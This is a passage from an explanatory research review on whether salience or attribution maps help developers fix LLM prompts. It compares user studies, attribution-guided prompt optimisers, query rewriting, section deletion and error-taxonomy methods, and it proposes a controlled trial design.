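A p-value of 0.08 is not a reason to discard the edit. The best estimate is still a drop of five percentage points in the failure rate, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to ten points. If the edit really fixes 9% of inputs and breaks 4%, as in the table, the developer would need about 400 inputs for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Reading the eight new failures is also worthwhile, because one false promise of a refund can do more harm than several curt replies.

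*Learning from Prompt itself* defines "drift" as the share of previously correct answers that a new prompt gets wrong. In the example, drift is 8 out of 160, or 5%. The paper's optimiser stops when drift exceeds 10%, but the results tables include only accuracy, so it is unclear how much drift the finished prompts caused.

Developers often save time by rerunning only the inputs that failed. This hides any correct answers that the edit broke, and it exaggerates the number of fixes if the model samples its output. If each of the 40 failures had a 30% chance of success on a second try, rerunning the unchanged prompt would appear to fix about 12 of them. Trying several edits on the same inputs and keeping the best one also exaggerates improvement. With five edits that make no real difference, the chance that at least one looks significantly better can reach about 12%, so the best-scoring edit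 needs a final test on new inputs.

### Ratings from developers

Most studies of people who use salience maps measure how helpful the maps seem. In the user study by Dong and colleagues, ten industry developers had 20 minutes to try PromptExp, the team's attribution tool. They gave average ratings of 4.2 out of 5 for the accuracy of five maps, 3.8 for how well the maps helped them understand four misclassified sentences, and 4.2 for how well the maps helped them shorten two prompts. Nobody worked without a map, and the first author was in the room to help.

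The shortening task came closest to real prompt editing. One prompt was for a Python function that checks whether all the characters in a string are different, and it included a rule against augmented assignment (shorthand such as "x += 1"). That rule had a low score, so a participant deleted it. But the score may have been low because the model ignored the rule, or because it would have avoided the shorthand anyway. Without the rule, the model is free to use the shorthand. Dong and colleagues present the shorter prompt as a successful use of the tool, but they don't report whether it still produced suitable code.

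Participants also gave lower ratings to maps of longer prompts. Ratings averaged 3.5 for a 33-word prompt, which is very short for a real system prompt, and one developer commented that the results may be hard to interpret when there are many tokens.

Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, which introduced FeatureSHAP. This method estimates Shapley values for meaningful parts of a prompt, such as a single requirement, instead of for tokens. The 37 participants, including 18 PhD students and seven people who worked in industry, rated six maps, three for model-written code and three for summaries of code. The median ratings for both faithfulness and usefulness were mostly 4 out of 5.

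For the faithfulness question, participants judged whether the most strongly highlighted parts mattered most to the model's output. They had no way to know this, so their answers measure plausibility. For the usefulness questions, they judged whether the highlights would help them accept, change or reject the output, but nobody had to make that decision or edit a prompt. One participant said that seeing the model emphasise the wrong part of a request would lead them to write a better prompt. Another worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the other requirements.

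*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), an interview-style study of 18 practitioners working with text data at a large technology company, is less directly relevant. Their difficulties with interpretability methods were nearly identical and came from how they framed the problem, the social side of such investigations and the lack of standard practices. The study may help explain why people don't adopt these methods, but it didn't measure whether the methods improved anyone's work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues note that there has been little evaluation of the tools built for data scientists.

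No published trial seems to have randomly assigned developers to fix prompts with or without a salience map. Tenney and colleagues write that editing and recomputing the map "can rapidly improve the prompt", but they support this with case studies. Tan and colleagues propose map-guided prompt editing as future work.

### An experiment with edited hotel reviews

The closest controlled experiment used text classifiers. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) recruited 173 crowd workers and showed them hotel reviews that a model had classified as genuine or fake. The workers had three minutes to edit each review to reduce the model's confidence in its classification, without changing what the review said about the hotel. They could see the model's new prediction after every edit.

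Each worker edited 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two practice reviews. Depending on the worker's group, the practice reviews had highlights from one attribution method or no highlights. The test reviews had no highlights for any group. The table shows how often workers reversed the prediction of BERT, which the team had trained for this task.

| Help during practice | Practice reviews reversed | Test reviews reversed |
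|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Integrated gradients significantly helped workers while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared on the test reviews. LIME didn't help in either phase. The best results came from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. Its word weights and the 20 words it most associated with each class showed workers how BERT tended to behave across thousands of reviews, and they could apply this to new reviews.

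Prompt debugging resembles both phases. The developer can see the map while editing, as in the practice phase, but the edited prompt then has to work on inputs without maps. These results suggest that a map of one failure may help the developer fix it but reveal little about the next one. Patterns across many failures could be more useful.

The experiment also gives some evidence of misplaced trust, because workers followed LIME's highlights more closely than those from integrated gradients, even though LIME's were less useful. With LIME, workers made 67% of their first substitutions among the 20% of words with the strongest highlights, compared with 51% with integrated gradients. The study had no group with random highlights, which would have shown how much of the benefit of integrated gradients came from highlighting the right words. LIME's failure makes it less likely that just any highlighting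 would have helped, but LIME's highlights aren't random, so they can't replace that comparison.

The task was also quite different from fixing a prompt, because workers were looking for harmless changes that would fool a classifier rather than ways to improve a model's behaviour. BERT is far simpler than a current chat model, and its decisions in this task may depend on a few key words.

### Optimisers that use attribution

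In automatic prompt optimisation, software proposes edits to a prompt and keeps those that score better on example tasks. Researchers can run the same optimiser with and without attribution scores, so differences in skill between human editors don't affect the comparison.

*Learning from Prompt itself* describes one such optimiser, Hierarchical Attribution Prompt Optimization (HAPO). It masks each segment of the prompt on failed examples, then picks four segments to change and tries replacing, deleting, reordering or refining them, or inserting new text. HAPO did better than the other methods in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It scored an average of 13 points higher than telling the model to think step by step.

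The gains over other optimisers were usually much smaller. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks, GPT-4o scored 85.9 with HAPO and 84.6 with TextGrad, an optimiser that uses written feedback from a model. Some starting scores also look odd. GPT-4o scored only 70 on grade-school mathematics with the step-by-step prompt, while another paper reports 91% for Qwen2.5-14B, a far smaller model, on the same dataset. In HAPO's evaluation, a language model marked each answer out of 100 for its steps and its result, so part of the improvement may come from answers that suited the marker better.

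The attribution formula raises a more serious doubt. The score of a segment is

average over failed examples of (loss without the segment − loss with the full prompt)

plus a smoothing term that carries over scores from earlier rounds. The paper suggests a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. On a failed example, the loss with the full prompt is already 1, so the difference is 0 if removing the segment changes nothing and −1 if removing it fixes the answer. HAPO then selects the segments with the highest scores. Taken literally, this favours the segments whose removal fixed the fewest failures. The formula may just have its sign reversed, or the software may work differently from the description, but it is hard to credit the gains to attribution without knowing which.

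The scores are also based on very little data. HAPO used 3% of each task for optimisation, which for BBH is eight or nine of about 280 questions. A model that gets 77% right would fail about two of them.

An ablation removes part of a system to see what it contributed. In one ablation of HAPO, GPT-4o answered questions about sports. It scored 76.8 with the full version and 71.9 without the instruction to prioritise weak segments when rewriting the prompt. A "randomized" version scored 70.2 and took eight rounds instead of four. On a task with images, the full version scored 65.7 and the randomised one 58.3. The comparison between the full and randomised versions is the most relevant in the paper, but the paper doesn't explain exactly what was randomised. The full version also had the complete rewriting instructions, so the gap could reflect more than the choice of segments.

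*PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its method in more detail. A language model identifies at most five independent segments in the prompt. For each segment, PMPO calculates the same difference in loss as HAPO, but averages it over all the training examples and uses minus the log-probability of the correct answer as the loss. A negative difference means that the prompt works better without the segment. PMPO gives this analysis to a model with each of the three hardest examples in turn, and asks for four rewrites each time. It keeps the new prompt with the lowest loss of the 12, provided it beats the current one.

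With Qwen2.5-14B, PMPO averaged 80.6% on BBH, compared with 78.0% for the best rival. When Zhao and colleagues removed the masking step, accuracy fell to 79.1%, which is still higher than the best rival's. Most of the advantage seems to come from generating many candidates and selecting them by loss, which doesn't require knowing which segment is at fault.

Even the 1.6 points are uncertain, because the results table gives no spread across repeated runs. Optimiser results depend heavily on chance, and the randomised version of HAPO varied by ±5.2 points. The ablation also removed the masking analysis instead of replacing it with a false one, so it can't show whether identifying the correct segments mattered or whether any list of suspicious segments would have encouraged more varied rewrites.

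### Rewriting search queries with and without scores

The cleanest comparison of this kind comes from search, where *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* used integrated gradients on two search models, SPLADE and TCT-ColBERT, to score each word of a query. A language model then rewrote the query, with instructions to keep the high-scoring words and clarify the low-scoring ones. For comparison, the same language model rewrote the queries without the scores.

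The table shows nDCG@10, a measure of search quality from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Search model and collection | Original query | Rewritten without scores | Rewritten with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE, medicine | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.364 |
| SPLADE, finance | 0.341 | 0.288 | 0.337 |
| SPLADE, science | 0.677 | 0.660 | 0.696 |
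| TCT-ColBERT, medicine | 0.390 | 0.339 | 0.394 |
| TCT-ColBERT, finance | 0.356 | 0.324 | 0.366 |
| TCT-ColBERT, science | – | 0.598 | 0.636 |

Rewriting the query with scores beat rewriting it without them in all six rows, by 5% to 22%. But rewriting without scores did worse than the original query in every row where the comparison is possible, and rewriting with scores ranged from 1% worse to 9% better than the original. The scores therefore mostly kept the rewriting model from making the results worse.

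The missing value would have produced the largest improvement for TCT-ColBERT. The paper gives 0.577 for the original queries and reports gains of up to 10% from that baseline. But its nDCG figures for the original queries are identical to those for a different measure at every cutoff. At a cutoff of one, they also differ from the precision, whereas the two match for the rewritten queries. This looks like a copying error that makes the original queries seem worse than they were.

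In one example, a language model rewrote the question "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", in which "nuggets" scored 0.65, "chicken" 0.22 and every other word below 0.02. Without the scores, the model only dropped "actually", but with them it produced a good rewrite, "What are the ingredients in chicken nuggets?" The scores showed which words to keep, and the model supplied "ingredients" itself.

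The paper has no control with random scores, which might also have helped by making the rewriting model more cautious about changing words. Finding the important words in a query of 3 to 12 words is also easier than finding the instruction responsible for an output in a system prompt. The scores explained a search model's ranking of documents, not a language model's answer.

Related work on training does include random controls. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) used gradient scores to find misleading words while training a classifier, and repeated the training with randomly chosen words. On the hardest test, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text was 0.244 (±0.015) with attribution and 0.261 (±0.020) with random words. The difference of 0.017 is about as large as the spreads, so it is weak evidence for the paper's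 conclusion that attribution provides a signal that random selection can't replicate.

### Optimisers that receive wrong answers

Improved accuracy doesn't prove that an optimiser correctly diagnosed what was wrong with the prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They studied optimisers in which a language model compares its answers with the correct ones, writes feedback on what should change, and revises the prompt accordingly. They ran these with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators.

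In some runs, the researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. For the science questions they used the next option in the list, and for the arithmetic they added a random number between −10 and 10 to the answer. If the feedback worked by identifying real faults, false answers should have led to worse prompts, but accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the three datasets. In another test, they asked the model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples, and the resulting prompt beat the original on two datasets.

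They attribute this to optimisers mostly adding general advice, such as to reason step by step, follow the required format or avoid answering "unknown". This advice can help even if the feedback behind it is wrong. However, the comparisons with 30 runs per version had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect and could easily have missed a moderate one. In the logic puzzles, leaving out the answers did hurt performance when the optimiser adopted each new prompt without testing it first.

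HAPO's published examples fit this explanation. For questions about dates, it began with a prompt to analyse the information carefully and select the right date. The final prompt required "meticulous step-by-step computation", a check of the format and an answer that exactly matched one of the options. The score rose from 95.4 in the second round to 99.2 in the seventh. For counting text in images, HAPO added a worked example and strict rules about the form of the answer, and the score more than doubled. A developer could have made these useful edits by reading a few failures.

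A fair test of an attribution-based optimiser would therefore shuffle its scores among the segments and leave everything else unchanged. If the optimiser did equally well with shuffled scores, the benefit would have to come from the rewriting and selection. Neither PMPO nor the query-rewriting method has been tested this way, and HAPO's randomised version is too poorly described to count as such a test.

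### Deleting sections, sorting errors and asking the model

Developers also have simpler ways than attribution to find an edit. For example, they can delete one section of the prompt at a time and rerun the whole test set. This is leave-one-out with the failure rate as its target, so it directly measures what the developer cares about.

*From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) did this with prompts that its optimiser, SAPO, had already improved. The first two rows show the effect of deleting a section, and the last two the effect of replacing a section with its original version. The numbers are changes in each task's own score.

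| Change to the finished prompt | SQuADv2 | TEval |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the role description | +0.021 | −0.074 |
| Delete the response format | −0.028 | −0.084 |
| Restore the original task instructions | −0.064 | −0.039 |
| Restore the original context | 0.000 | −0.016 |

The role description seems to have helped on TEval but not on SQuADv2, where the rewritten context did not help either. A developer can act on results like these without interpreting a heatmap. Testing four sections on 200 inputs takes 1,000 answers, including 200 for the full prompt. The method can miss a harmful sentence in a section that is useful overall, but the developer can split that section and test its parts. Small gains such as the 0.021 need confirmation on new inputs.

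Another option is to ignore the prompt at first and sort the failures. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) runs the original prompt several times on a set of problems and collects the wrong answers. A stronger model reads them, identifies where the reasoning first goes wrong and groups the errors into categories. The method drops categories that occur in only one problem, writes advice about the most common ones and adds it to the end of the prompt.

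With GPT-4.1-mini, the error-based method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.1% to 69.1%. Two established optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, reached 67.7% and 67.2%. The error-based method also used fewer tokens, averaging 2.3 million per benchmark compared with 6.5 million for GEPA and 10.5 million for MIPROv2. Its accuracy gain was 6 points on one logic dataset but less than 1 point on general-knowledge questions.

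This method can add an instruction missing from the prompt, which a salience map can't score. It also looks for patterns across many failures, the kind of information that helped most in the hotel review experiment. But much of the advice is general, such as to double-check every algebraic step, so the doubts Melcer and colleagues raised apply here too. Singh and colleagues show that the finished prompts work better, but they don't show that each error category was correct.

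The option that takes the least computation is to ask a model which part of the prompt caused the output. Vitale and colleagues compared this with FeatureSHAP by adding an irrelevant requirement from another task to a prompt. They gave GPT-5-mini the prompt and the output, and asked it to divide a total score of 1 among the parts of the prompt. The irrelevant requirement should have scored 0. Across eight combinations of model and task, its average score was between 0.009 and 0.035 with FeatureSHAP and between 0.014 and 0.031 with GPT-5-mini. Each method did better in some combinations, and both did far better than random scoring, which gave the requirement an average of 0.15 to 0.19.

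The test favoured FeatureSHAP because the team kept only cases where adding the requirement left the output unchanged. FeatureSHAP calculates its scores from changes in the output, so it was bound to do well on such cases. GPT-5-mini had a different advantage, as it could detect that a request for a binary search didn't belong in a task about strings. In a real failure, the responsible passage is usually on topic, so GPT-5-mini's answer could be plausible but wrong. Still, asking it takes only one call, and the developer can test its suggestion the same way as one from a salience map.

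The published costs are hard to compare because some cover only a diagnosis and others a finished prompt.

| Approach | Cost | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model | 1 call | suspected parts for one output |
| FeatureSHAP, code generation | about 7 altered prompts, or $0.002 with GPT-4.1-nano | a map of one output |
| Deleting or replacing four sections | 1,000 answers for 200 inputs | the effect of each section on the test results |
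| HAPO | 2,080 calls on average | a new prompt for one task |
| PMPO | about 20 minutes on one data-centre processor | a new prompt for one task |
| Error categories | 2.3 million tokens on average | a new prompt for one benchmark |

No study has compared salience maps, deleting prompt sections and sorting errors on the same broken prompts. For a developer with a good test set, deleting sections or sorting errors is probably the better starting point, because the results cover many inputs. A salience map has a clearer advantage when the prompt is long, only one failure is known and there is no test set.

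### A trial with real, random and missing maps

A trial could settle much of this by giving three groups of developers broken prompts to fix, one with a real salience map, one with a random map and one with no map. All three groups would have the same editor, the same amount of time and unlimited reruns of the prompt. Otherwise, a benefit from rerunning the prompt could look like a benefit from the map.

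The random map has to look convincing. Researchers can make one by shuffling the real scores among sentences of similar length and type, so that instructions swap scores with other instructions. The map then has as many dark patches as before, but mostly in the wrong places. At the end, they can ask participants to guess which kind of map they had. If most guess correctly, the comparison is less reliable because people may have ignored the random maps.

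The broken prompts should include different kinds of failure, such as a mistake in an example, two conflicting instructions, a rule the model ignores and a missing instruction. Some of the prompts should come from real products, because planted causes tend to be unusually strong. Maps might help with conflicting instructions but waste time when an instruction is missing, and an average over a single kind of failure would not show this difference.

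The main outcome would be the failure rate of each finished prompt on inputs the participants never saw, including inputs the original prompt handled correctly. The researchers could also record the time taken and the number of reruns. If people have to judge the answers, they shouldn't know which group a prompt came from. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), for example, participants looked for systematic differences between two sets of texts, with or without a list of telling word patterns. Someone outside the study then scored their answers without knowing who had seen the patterns.

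Developers differ a lot in skill, so each should work under all three conditions, in a random order and with different prompts. If the failure rates of the finished prompts have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 140 finished prompts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions. That is roughly 70 developers fixing six prompts each. Comparing each developer's results across conditions could reduce the required sample, while correcting for multiple comparisons would increase it.

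Paying the developers would be the main expense. Scoring 420 prompts on 200 inputs each takes 84,000 answers, which would cost about $380 at the prompt length and prices assumed earlier for leave-one-out.

If real maps beat random ones, the information in the scores helps people edit. If both work equally well and better than no map, highlighting probably just makes people read the prompt more carefully, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter. Random maps could also do worse than no map, which would show how much harm an unfaithful map can do to someone who trusts it.

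Researchers could first run a version that needs fewer resources, using an automatic optimiser to compare real scores, shuffled scores and no scores. With 30 runs per condition, as in the main experiments by Melcer and colleagues, this would take 90 runs, or about 30 hours for PMPO on one processor. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many runs, or five days.
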